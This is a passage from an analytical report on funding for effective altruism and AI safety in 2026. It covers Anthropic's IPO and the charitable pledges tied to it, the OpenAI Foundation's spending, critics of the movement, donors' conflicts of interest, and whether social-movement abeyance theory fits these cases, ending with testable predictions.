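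The core's long support for the field became a weakness in this dispute because opponents could claim that a few rich donors had bought public concern. Public alarm in 2023 had gone beyond what those donors funded, and the British government had its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but years of grants from the same donors made the accusation easier to believe.

Funding and jobs still kept growing. The AI Security Institute now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the total slightly lower, at about 100 employees, and reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

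Support and reputation therefore fell at different times for AI safety, but together for effective altruism. AI safety funding fell sharply in the winter of 2022, when much of the public had not yet formed a view of the subject. The organized political attacks came in 2025 and 2026, when the field had more money than ever. Only the months between November 2022 and the summer of 2023 look like a hostile period for both the movement and AI safety work, and even then AI safety was attracting the attention that would help it grow.

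## Anthropic's new wealth and the next wave of giving

While political groups were attacking the AI safety community in 2026, some of its members were becoming very rich. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public in November. Its co-founders and about half of its staff had already promised stock to charity, and several of the co-founders had old ties to effective altruism. The offering and these pledges have improved the movement's financial prospects more than anything else since FTX collapsed. But by late November, charities had received very little of the money, and most of it may never go to AI safety.

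### Promises made in stock

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) divides the promised giving into a company fund, employees' pledges with a company match, and the co-founders' pledge. All of it is in stock, so its value changes daily. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, about 5.6% above the offer price. The table uses the offer price.

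| Source | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but it owns the fund | Anthropic |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion (est.) | Pledged through a company program | Employees |
| Company match on those pledges | About $46 billion (est.) | Follows from the employees' pledges | Employees |
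| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable | The co-founders, who have not decided |

The two employee figures scale down TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching donations from Anthropic, made when the shares traded at about $95. Anthropic matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one and those pledged by newer employees one to one.

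Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, the 80% they have pledged is worth $112 billion. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based the lower estimate on the last private share price. The pledge's value therefore rose by more than $30 billion in under a month, although the co-founders promised nothing more. In its stock market filing, Anthropic describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

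The Public Benefit Fund is firmer, but it is the least likely of these sources to pay for independent AI safety work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company already does its safety research in-house because that research also has commercial value. The fund is instead for things such as large gifts to ordinary nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and Anthropic develops the example of helping workers displaced by AI. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

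### When the money can move

Most shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, or until mid-May 2027, though rules tied to the company's results could release them sooner. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, writes that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs.

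Some employees could sell earlier. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former staff, directors and consultants could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. More shares become eligible for sale between 15 December and 2 February, but these include outside investors' shares, so their total value is a poor guide to how much employees could give this winter.

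Even a completed gift may not reach a charity quickly. Many employees use donor-advised funds, which let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, with no legal deadline for paying the money out. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Americans had over $300 billion in such accounts and that about a quarter of it goes to charities each year. That average is respectable, but some donors empty their accounts every December while others never touch them.

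What Anthropic itself had committed by late November was small by comparison, and almost none of it was for AI safety:

- $200 million to study and respond to AI's effects on jobs.
- $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI.
- $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local groups.
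- $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. This is political spending and does not count as charity.

The US Treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children. This is the first gift publicly linked to a co-founder, and it will not go to AI safety.

### The co-founders and effective altruism

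Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was connected with effective altruism before it had a name. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, draws on a New York Times investigation that traced the connection to 2008 and to GiveWell, the charity recommender. In a 2010 guest post on GiveWell's blog, Amodei explained how he was choosing between a tuberculosis charity and a vaccination charity for a $10,000 gift. He leaned toward the tuberculosis charity because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, and he later changed his mind.

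Dario Amodei became a close friend of Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who announced Open Philanthropy's pause on new longtermist grants in 2022. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Their 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism". The Times also reported that other co-founders were strongly interested in the movement when they lived together in San Francisco.

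Since FTX, the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the effective altruism label. In 2023 Dario told a Times podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Shultz finds this absurd, given her marriage. But both statements are mainly about the name, and by then many people in AI safety had dropped it but kept the ideas. The Amodeis' remarks fit that pattern at least as well as they fit a plan to hide something.

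There is less evidence about the staff. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) reports a former employee's recollection that an interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on it. This suggests the early company cared about giving, but it is one man's memory of one interview. About half the staff now take part in the matching program, but that is weak evidence of support for effective altruism, since an offer of three free shares for every one given would attract generous people of any philosophy. Some employees have reportedly said they will give to organizations connected with effective altruism, but nobody has published a count.

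### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), the best-known forecast of this giving, came out six months before the offering. It compared AI fortunes with the industrial fortunes of Carnegie and Rockefeller and the technology fortunes that followed. Ransohoff, who runs the public goods team at the payments company Stripe, added up the holdings of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's co-founders and Anthropic's employees. The Next Web gives the total as roughly $370 billion. If the owners paid out 10% of that each year, charities would get $37 billion a year.

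Ransohoff's estimate of total assets has held up well. It included about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake and $150 billion for Anthropic's people. At the offer price, their pledges and the match came to about $178 billion. Ransohoff could not have known about the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October.

The 10% is much more doubtful. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people's giving stayed at around 1% or 1.5% a year, even after very public campaigns to increase it. At those rates, $370 billion would yield about $4–6 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Ransohoff, because the lower rates apply to everything rich people own, while her 10% applies only to money already set aside or promised for charity. The comparison fits the co-founders fairly well,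 since they still own their shares and can change their minds. The same contributor thought the estimate might also be far too low.

Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), written by a professional adviser to donors, is more dismissive. It describes similar excitement in the past about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and predicts that the new money will change less than people think. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thought that people who believe AI is dangerous and transformative have an unusually good reason to hurry.

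### The OpenAI Foundation

Almost 60% of the assets Ransohoff counts belong to the OpenAI Foundation, which did not come from the old core of AI safety funders. The foundation is the nonprofit that emerged from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring with about a quarter of the company. In 2026 it announced a budget of $1 billion, less than half of 1% of its $220 billion stake. Ransohoff assumes $22 billion, and replacing that figure with $1 billion lowers her yearly total from $37 billion to $16 billion. Some effective altruists complained that $1 billion was far too little, since the foundation's assets may grow faster than it can learn to spend them.

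The foundation divides its work into life sciences, AI's economic impact, support for communities, and "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience team, which works on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the work on model safety is clearly AI safety work as this report uses the term, although biosecurity and cybersecurity overlap with it where the danger comes from people misusing advanced AI.

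Manifund's guess that the foundation would spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026 happens to equal a quarter of the budget, which is what AI resilience would get if the four areas received equal shares. If the AI resilience money were also split evenly, model safety would get about $60 million. That would still make the foundation one of the larger funders in the field, though far behind Coefficient Giving. There is no good way to replace these guesses until the foundation publishes its AI grants.

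### How much might reach AI safety

AI safety is competing with many other causes for Anthropic's money. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism, told Pollard that the money offered a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes posts that argue for a huge vaccination program and claim that donors could spend $50 billion a year well. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been building a supply chain for the mobile phones that recipients need. Animal charities also expect money.

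The following calculation estimates how much money AI safety might receive from Anthropic's co-founders and employees in a typical year from 2028 onward, when they should be free to sell their shares. The assumptions are this report's own.

1. They have $178 billion to give, including the company match, at the offer price.
2. They honor three-quarters of it, because the largest pledge is revocable.
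3. They pay out 5% a year, half of Ransohoff's rate and more than three times the rate that Asterisk's contributor considers normal.
4. One-fifth goes to AI safety. Coefficient Giving spent about 40% of its 2025 total on AI, so this would follow if half of the money went to donors with similar tastes and the other half went entirely to other causes.

The result is $178 billion × 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.20, or about $1.3 billion a year. Established and new funders together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so this would increase the field's philanthropic funding by about 70%.

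The estimate depends most on the payout rate. It is $400 million at 1.5% a year and $2.7 billion at 10%. Even the low figure is about five times what the three main funders gave in 2023, when small AI safety groups were struggling to stay open. But $1.3 billion is 3.5% of Ransohoff's headline $37 billion, so anyone who takes that whole sum to be for AI safety will be badly misled.

Spending the new money would also take people. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, warned Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Existing institutions could therefore matter a good deal. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and one of two expected main vehicles for the new money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said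 in July that it might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". If Anthropic's donors use it, the grantmakers who stayed through the lean period will have preserved an organization that can distribute their money, much as the National Woman's Party gave lobbyists of the 1970s a house next to Congress.

### The critics of 2026

The press noticed effective altruism's return before Anthropic's public offering. In *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, published in August, Dina (2026) found it ironic that a movement that "nearly collapsed" after one donor's fraud was about to receive a larger fortune. "Nearly collapsed" is an exaggeration, since the Centre for Effective Altruism's own figures show only a moderate fall in engagement after 2022, followed by growth. The Economist ran a cover story on the movement in October.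 The most hostile essays came out on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

Stock thinks utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, makes it easy for people to deceive themselves into believing that whatever suits them is also good for the world. Her examples are effective altruists who justified mansions and expensive vegan restaurants as ways of attracting rich converts. Claims about motives are hard to test, but her worry applies to the pledges. A co-founder who expects Anthropic's shares to keep rising can always argue that waiting another year will do more good. That argument is sometimes correct, but someone who never meant to give could make it too.

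Shultz objects more to who decides where the money goes. He thinks effective altruists believe they understand the future better than other people and so know best where their riches should go, which makes them no different, in his view, from other wealthy people with pet causes. He also dislikes putting numbers on human lives. His complaint about unaccountable donors is serious, and it applies equally to any large private foundation. Dustin Moskovitz's decisions in 2024 showed how much two people's preferences can shape a field. Shultz's account of the staff is weaker because he groups open effective altruists with secret ones and the merely "EA-curious", which would include nearly anyone at Anthropic who has thought about where to donate.

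People at organizations connected with the movement have responded mainly to the concern about depending on a few rich donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role. This addresses the risk to charities but not Shultz's objection, which would presumably apply as much to a thousand effective altruist millionaires as to seven billionaires.

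The effect of all this on public opinion is unknown. Rethink Priorities' surveys date from 2024 and early 2025, before these articles appeared and before Netflix announced *The Altruists*, a drama series about Bankman-Fried, in May 2025. Only about 1% of Americans knew what effective altruism was, so if the series is popular, it could easily be how many people first learn about the movement.

### Donors who own part of an AI company

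AI safety groups test AI companies' models, criticize their policies and sometimes campaign for laws that would slow the companies down. If those groups are funded from Anthropic stock, their donors lose money whenever this work makes Anthropic less valuable. Fear of a donor's disapproval can influence the groups even without a threat, as Moskovitz accepted in 2024.

Anthropic already faced a version of this objection when it announced Claude Corps in June, and Fortune (2026) reported the comparison with a fox in a henhouse. The program pays its fellows and gives each of at least 400 host organizations $10,000 and free Claude credits. This is useful help for the nonprofits, but it also gets several hundred organizations used to Anthropic's product.

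Giving the shares away would not fully remove the conflict, because the seven co-founders would still be in charge of Anthropic while their grantees judged its conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock that gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. They could donate every ordinary share they own and keep those votes. They do not have complete control, because a separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the board.

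The older funders have a milder form of the same conflict of interest, because Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give if Anthropic does well. Tallinn's giving is the best reason to think the conflict need not determine what funders support. He wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, and he funds groups that press for them, even though such rules could cost Anthropic a great deal.

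Whether the new wealth counts as a revival of the movement depends partly on when these donors joined it. Dario Amodei was weighing charities with GiveWell in 2010, twelve years before FTX failed, so the institutions that survived the hostile period can take little credit for his views or his fortune. His giving would show that the movement's old network had lasted, which is evidence of abeyance on Johsua's wider reading. It would be much weaker evidence of what the core achieved after 2022. CEA's renewed growth in 2025 is better evidence of revival, because it came before anyone could sell Anthropic shares on the stock market.

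The money could also lead to absorption. Anthropic does its own safety research in-house, and if independent groups come to depend on its shareholders, an AI company and its owners will be paying for much of the safety work both inside and outside the company. Berger told Semafor that with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". If Anthropic's donors, or the grantmakers they hire, fund people who think Anthropic is behaving badly, that would suggest the independent groups have not been absorbed.

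The new money also weakens a protection that helped in 2022, when the field's other big donors had fortunes unconnected with FTX. Now the co-founders, the employees, and to some extent Moskovitz and Tallinn all hold Anthropic shares, so a collapse in the share price would reduce the wealth of both new and old donors.

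## How the cases compare and what they predict

Anthropic's money will reach a movement that has already survived its worst years, and how it survived may affect what happens next. Taylor drew her five features from the National Woman's Party, and nobody seems to have scored other movements on them. The table does, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The scores are rough judgments, and every feature has equal weight. The peace column covers groups that survived until 1992, and the last column leaves out safety teams inside AI companies.

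| Feature | National Woman's Party | Peace groups | EA's community institutions | AI safety organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving members | 2: some stayed for fifty years or more | 1: four core groups were very old, but most small ones dated from the 1980s | 1: the main institutions lasted, but many veterans drifted away from local groups | 1: many leaders were there before 2022, but most staff were not |
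| Commitment to the aim | 2: one amendment for over forty years | 1: many survivors put other goals ahead of nuclear weapons | 1: CEA kept its broad principles, while 80,000 Hours narrowed to AI | 1: the aim held, but good jobs meant that few people had to make sacrifices for it |
| Exclusiveness | 2: leaders would not let branches recruit | 1: groups spoke mainly to committed activists, but their ideas became less exclusive | 0: CEA put off growth for about a year, then pursued it | 0: staff more than doubled in three years |
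| Centralization | 2: Alice Paul kept control | 0: thousands of separate groups | 1: CEA coordinates, but Effective Ventures broke up | 1: separate organizations that depend on a few grantmakers |
| Culture | 2: memories of jail, and a shared house | 2: broader explanations of war suited the people who stayed | 1: conferences and pledges continued, but many people dropped the name | 1: shared ideas and meeting places, but little common identity |
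| Total | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The Party's perfect score was inevitable, but among the other cases, those that grew more tended to score lower. Staff counts in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* imply that nearly two-thirds of the people working full-time on AI safety in 2025 had arrived after FTX failed. Effective altruism's institutions also have plenty of turnover. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports 14 departures in 2025 from an organization that began the year with 42 people, although CEA thought most of them were for the best.

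Some of Taylor's features may be effects of decline as much as defenses against it. An organization that shrinks from 60,000 members to 1,400 becomes exclusive whether or not its leaders want that, and the people left will mostly be the committed ones.

The features also look like substitutes for money. Loyal volunteers and a shared belief let a group run on very little, as the Party had to do for decades. Effective altruism's decline lasted about two years, and the donors behind AI safety stayed rich throughout. A field with $80 million a year can pay staff instead of relying on volunteers. Lightcone Infrastructure is the exception, since its staff took large pay cuts when the money ran out, and it is also the organization in the last column that most resembles the Party. The low scores therefore suggest that most of AI safety never had to survive in the way Taylor describes, not that it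 was fragile.

### Damage a movement does to itself

Johsua notes that in Taylor's account the whole process depends on factors outside the movement. The women's movement in Franco's Spain is an extreme example. *Social movements in abeyance in non-democracies* (2015), which draws on published documents and 17 interviews, argues that the dictatorship forced the movement into abeyance and shaped where women organized, what they aimed for and what they did.

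Effective altruism did much of the damage to itself, which could undermine several of the features at once. Centralization is less useful if members no longer trust the people at the center. A culture of loyalty is also harder to maintain, because members cannot tell themselves that they were right and the public was wrong.

In May 2025 an EA Forum member looked for movements with a similar history. Each had to have started among an intellectual or academic elite, gained influence by persuasion, suffered a serious and partly self-inflicted scandal, and then declined. The five on the final list were New Atheism, the Saint-Simonians of nineteenth-century France, the Technocracy movement, Moral Re-Armament and the early Quakers. Only the Quakers recovered, and the member concluded that recovery is historically unlikely.

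That conclusion does not follow from the sample. The author chose the cases by hand, using memory, the internet and suggestions from a language model. Decline after the scandal was one of the criteria, which excluded any movement that had a scandal and did not decline. The post also assumes that effective altruism is in decline, and the author stated this assumption more clearly after a commenter objected. The cases are still useful for seeing how a scandal damages a movement, although the post gets some of the history wrong.

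The Technocrats wanted engineers to run North America's economy, with certificates based on energy in place of money. Howard Scott, their leader, had run a small group in New York from 1919 to 1921. During the Depression he found a base at Columbia University, and by the end of 1932 he was famous. Reporters then began to question his engineering credentials. In January 1933 he tried to answer his critics on national radio, but his speech was so vague and confusing that it made things worse. His main colleagues at Columbia broke with him later that month (the post wrongly dates the break to 1932).

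The movement split. Scott's rivals formed the Continental Committee on Technocracy, which had faded by 1936, and Scott built a new organization, Technocracy Inc., around himself. It lasted for decades, and Scott ran it until he died in 1970. Its members wore matching gray suits and drove gray cars. The post covers these later decades only briefly, but they are the most useful part of the case for testing Taylor's theory. Technocracy Inc. would score about as well as the National Woman's Party on Taylor's five features, but no mass movement ever returned for it to rejoin.

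Technocracy's decline has at least two plausible explanations. Scott, who had embarrassed the movement, stayed in charge of what was left, so anyone who wanted Technocracy without him had nowhere to go. The New Deal and the war also made the problem he talked about seem less urgent, and the economic collapse that Technocrats kept predicting did not come. Peace groups faced a similar loss of urgency when the Soviet Union dissolved.

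The Quakers had a scandal of comparable size. James Nayler was one of their most gifted preachers, and many outsiders took him for their leader. In 1656 he rode into Bristol while his followers sang hosannas, in imitation of Christ's entry into Jerusalem. The post says this was on Palm Sunday, but it was in October. Parliament convicted him of blasphemy and ordered him whipped, branded and imprisoned. George Fox, the movement's founder, had already fallen out with Nayler and stayed away from him.

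The post credits the recovery to Fox's willingness to decentralize and to a set of rules, the *Testimony of the Brethren*, that other leaders issued in 1666. But the rules came ten years after the scandal and were aimed mainly at a later group of dissenters. They also centralized power in one important way, by putting the judgment of the assembled meeting above that of any individual who claimed to be inspired. Fox had been in prison for more than two years when the rules were issued, and after his release he spent years setting up local meetings that answered to larger ones. The Quakers also had a common fund, which Margaret Fell had started in 1654 to support traveling preachers and prisoners. This arrangement is close to Taylor's centralization, except that authority belonged more to meetings and written rules than to one person.

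The Quakers are a poor match for effective altruism in other ways, as the post's author admits. They were a mass movement, and after 1660 the authorities jailed thousands of them, so persecution may have done as much as reform to hold them together. Their recovery was also limited, since their numbers in England probably peaked around 1680 and then fell for well over a century.

New Atheism, which grew out of a few bestsellers attacking religion, had no organization that could settle a dispute. It split in 2011 over the writer Rebecca Watson's complaint about sexual harassment and Richard Dawkins's dismissive response, and its members drifted into other causes. Meanwhile, the share of Americans with no religion kept rising. A cause can evidently advance after the movement most associated with it has broken up, and AI safety's growth since 2022 might be another example.

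With so few cases, any lesson is tentative, but abeyance theory probably needs an extra condition for self-inflicted damage: someone other than the discredited person must have the authority to make changes and the resources to keep going. Effective altruism met that condition fairly well. Bankman-Fried was a donor and did not run its main institutions, so nobody had to remove him from them. CEA got a new chief executive, Effective Ventures paid its settlement and broke up, and the largest remaining funder had no money in FTX. The post also described the lack of a single leader as an advantage, but argued that it made dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna even riskier.

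The post's forecast was that effective altruism would evaporate slowly, as its institutions lost money, members and influence and people stopped describing their work in its terms. So far it looks right about people dropping the name, but wrong about the institutions losing money and members.

### Could abeyance theory be wrong?

The most common complaint about studies like Taylor's is that they look only at survivors. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, calls this "selection on the dependent variable".

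McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid this by choosing communities before knowing whether they had protested. They studied 20 American communities that faced proposals for large energy projects with officially recognized environmental risks. Most theories of protest would predict an opposition movement in many of them. Only one developed one, and it accounted for 24 of the 28 protests in the study. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for the jobs it would bring.

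McAdam was studying how movements begin, but the same problem arises with movements that come back, because Taylor started with a revival and worked backward. The best reply is that she was mainly explaining how an organization keeps itself going from the inside, and McAdam accepts that studying individual movements is appropriate for that kind of question. This reply supports the five features as a description of how a group holds together, but not the further claim that holding together brings about a revival. Technocracy Inc., for example, held together without reviving.

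The peace surveys and Kim's study of environmental groups come closer to McAdam's remedy because they included groups that closed. Researchers could do the same for effective altruism by tracing every recipient of FTX Future Fund money, including individuals such as students, and comparing those who already had ties to the older funders with those who didn't. Recipients with such ties may have been stronger to begin with, so the comparison would have to account for size and experience. It would still be far better evidence than the histories of a few large organizations.

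A more serious problem is that scholars can call almost any quiet period abeyance once the movement has returned, and if it never returns, they can say it is still in abeyance. Taylor and Crossley write that pockets of activity may continue after a movement declines, but almost any movement probably leaves some. Johsua adds that what looks like the birth or death of a movement often conceals a turning point. That may be a useful warning to historians, but it also lets scholars reinterpret nearly any case that seems to contradict the theory.

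Effective altruism shows how easily these labels change. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* says that people often spoke of the movement in the past tense after Bankman-Fried's conviction, then cites a Financial Times article arguing that it is back. Someone applying Taylor's theory in 2023 might have predicted either the movement's end or its return.

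A movement can also go quiet because it is succeeding. ANU's *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements* reports that in 1976, activists in Australia's Women's Electoral Lobby were already complaining that the media thought the women's movement was over because they were no longer in the streets, when the movement's influence on policy was only beginning. Dean (2012) describes much of the writing on British feminism after the 1970s, including Bagguley's article on abeyance, as consistently gloomy. Observers who measure the wrong activity may see a decline that did not happen.

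The ANU project aimed to develop criteria for deciding whether a movement is flourishing, in abeyance or over, which suggests scholars lacked good ones. It also lists other explanations for why movements fade. Intense activism may be impossible to sustain for long in any climate. A movement that succeeds may also turn into something else as its members move into professional careers and new institutions. This second explanation fits AI safety researchers who took jobs in government at least as well as abeyance does.

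The outside-demand explanation has the same weakness. It is a type of "political opportunity" theory, in which conditions outside a movement largely determine whether it can grow. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, repeats a warning that the concept could become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment". If ChatGPT, a summit, a new government and a stock market boom all count as outside demand, then one can always find some outside demand to explain growth.

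Some evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, Minkoff (1997) examined how the American civil rights movement affected feminist protest between 1955 and 1985. Growth in the number of civil rights organizations helped feminist protest spread, but civil rights protests did so only when political conditions were favorable. Minkoff concludes that protest spreads from one movement to others when there is a lasting base of organizations and allies hold power. For AI safety, the core would be part of that base, and the public alarm of 2023 would be part of the favorable conditions. Minkoff also expected a crowded field to eventually make it harder for new groups to find resources, which could matter if Anthropic's donors finance many similar organizations at once.

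To make the theory capable of failing, a claim of abeyance should have to meet four conditions:

1. Members, money or active organizations fall by at least a fifth and stay down for more than a year.
2. A core that someone could name before the revival keeps its aims and contacts throughout.
3. When the movement revives, people or money from the core turn up in the new organizations far more often than the core's size would suggest.
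4. Similar groups without such a core do worse.

If the first condition does not hold, there was no abeyance to explain. If the first two hold but either of the others does not, the theory is wrong about that case. A core that goes forty years, roughly one working lifetime, without a revival should also count as a failure. The numbers are arbitrary, but any reasonable numbers agreed in advance would be better than none.

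The National Woman's Party meets the first three conditions. It meets the third because so many of NOW's founders belonged to it. Nobody has properly tested the fourth, and Turkish feminism counts against it because it came back without a core.

AI safety does not meet the first condition, because its older funders kept giving and its worst period lasted about nine months. Effective altruism is a borderline case. Its decline lasted long enough, but CEA's figures do not show whether it was deep enough. By this rule, the movement may have been in abeyance while the AI safety work it supported was not.

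### Five predictions for the next two years

Remobilization is the renewed growth of a movement's membership, money and activity after a hostile period, and for effective altruism it seems to have begun in 2025. If a core sustained the movement and its AI safety work until then, it should visibly affect what comes next. The table lists five predictions, with the result expected under each explanation. These predictions are inferences from the earlier cases, not Taylor's own, and results between the two thresholds would not favor either explanation.

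The core here consists of the five older funders (Coefficient Giving, SFF, the LTFF, Longview and Macroscopic) and five other institutions that existed in November 2022 (CEA, 80,000 Hours, GovAI, Lightcone and MATS).

| Prediction and measure | Date | If a core carried the work | If outside demand did | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans lead new organizations: the share of AI safety nonprofits founded in 2025–27 whose founder or head worked or trained at a core institution before 2025 | End of 2028 | At least half | A third or less | Open, though a few early cases fit the core |
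| Newcomers reject the EA name: a survey of people who entered AI safety after 2022 | End of 2027 | Most have used an EA program, but fewer than half call themselves effective altruists | Most have never used an EA program | Partly borne out |
| Control is contested: a public challenge forces a change in the leadership or board of a core institution | End of 2028 | At least one | None, because newcomers build their own institutions | Not borne out |
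| Dropped causes return: the share of SFF's grants for catastrophes other than AI and biological risks | 2028 grants | At least 5% | Under 1% | Partly borne out, at other funders |
| Funding stays concentrated: the largest funder's share of the money on Manifund's list | 2028 grants | At least half | A third or less | Borne out so far |

The one-third threshold for new leaders comes from the British AI Safety Institute. The British government created it in response to outside demand, but two of its first six research leaders still had clear ties to effective altruist institutions. Roughly a third is therefore what one might expect if the core is only one of several useful sources of people. Some early examples look more favorable. Kairos took over a mentoring scheme from CEA, and the Transformative AI Fund succeeded the LTFF. But these are easy to find because they grew directly out of older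 institutions, and a proper count would have to include groups that nobody in the network has heard of.

The prediction could also fail for a reason that has little to do with either explanation. If the best graduates of MATS and GovAI join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, few of them will start nonprofits, even though the core trained them successfully. *Survey of AI safety* (2026) includes the views that the field's greatest shortage is now people, not money, and that most fellowships work as internship programs for the AI companies.

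The prediction about the name comes from Nancy Whittier's study of the women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, between 1969 and 1992. *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* argues that each group of activists forms its identity from the conditions it finds on joining and then keeps that identity, so the movement changes as new groups replace old ones. People who joined AI safety after 2022 encountered effective altruism as the movement associated with FTX, so Whittier's argument implies that many will never adopt the name, even if older members become comfortable with it again. CEA says that existing members are more willing to publicly associate themselves with effective altruism, but it has no comparable evidence about newcomers.

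A survey would have to ask researchers about the programs they attended as well as the effective altruist label. A researcher who took a course from an effective altruist group and then avoided the label is evidence for a core, while one who has never come across the movement is evidence for outside demand. Rethink Priorities' surveys of the American public cannot settle this, because so few respondents know what effective altruism is. The training programs could add two questions to their application forms, though some applicants might not answer honestly.

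Some newcomers have no tie to effective altruism. The political commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" along with the AFL-CIO, the American union federation. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement on the right, which gives Dossier a motive to exaggerate their influence. Yet it concedes that the two men's doubts about AI may well be genuine and that the organizers did not create them. We would expect this if the concern arose outside effective altruism and people with more experience and money helped organize it.

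The prediction about control is the least certain of the five. Members of the National Woman's Party fought over its leadership in 1947 and 1953, when it was shrinking, but the feminists of the 1960s mostly founded their own groups instead of trying to take it over. A contest for control is more likely this time because the old institutions control most of the money. CEA has also said it wants to take more responsibility for the whole movement, which gives critics an organization to challenge. One writer on the forum has already argued that MacAskill should not be close to the leadership and that the movement will be winning only when a new generation overshadows its Oxford founders.

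But this is just an opinion, and effective altruists have few ways to act on it. The Party's members could at least try to elect new officers. Attendees of CEA's conferences do not choose its board, and grantees do not choose Coefficient Giving's. Dissatisfied members or donors would probably leave quietly, which this measure would miss.

A better test is whether neglected causes return. In 2025 SFF gave only about 0.5% of its grants to catastrophic risks other than AI and biological ones. If there is much more money by 2028 and hardly any of it funds work on nuclear war or on feeding people after a disaster, it will be hard to argue that the core was keeping the movement's older aims alive.

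There are some signs of a return elsewhere. Good Ventures is willing to fund research on digital minds again, but that is an AI topic, so outside demand could explain the change just as well. Animal welfare is a clearer example. The Animal Welfare Fund, which is part of CEA, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Interest in AI does not easily explain increased giving to farmed animals, although some of the donors may have made their money from AI. The fund also got a full-time head and a new strategy, so better management may explain some of the increase.

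Funding is the easiest prediction to check. Coefficient Giving accounted for 72% of the money on Manifund's list in 2025 and about 54% of what Manifund expected for 2026. Donations from Anthropic's co-founders and employees could move that share a long way in either direction. Suppose they give AI safety $1.3 billion a year from 2028, on top of the $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's own grants stay at $1 billion. Its share would fall to about 32% if none of the new money went through it and rise to 73% if all of it did. It would need about 44% of the new money to keep its share at half.

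The movement's efforts to find more donors also depend on its largest donor. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Coefficient Giving is the biggest funder of charities that raise money for other charities, and its budget for effective giving and careers has risen from about $10 million a year to about $30 million. If those charities succeed, Coefficient Giving's share of the movement's total funding will fall.
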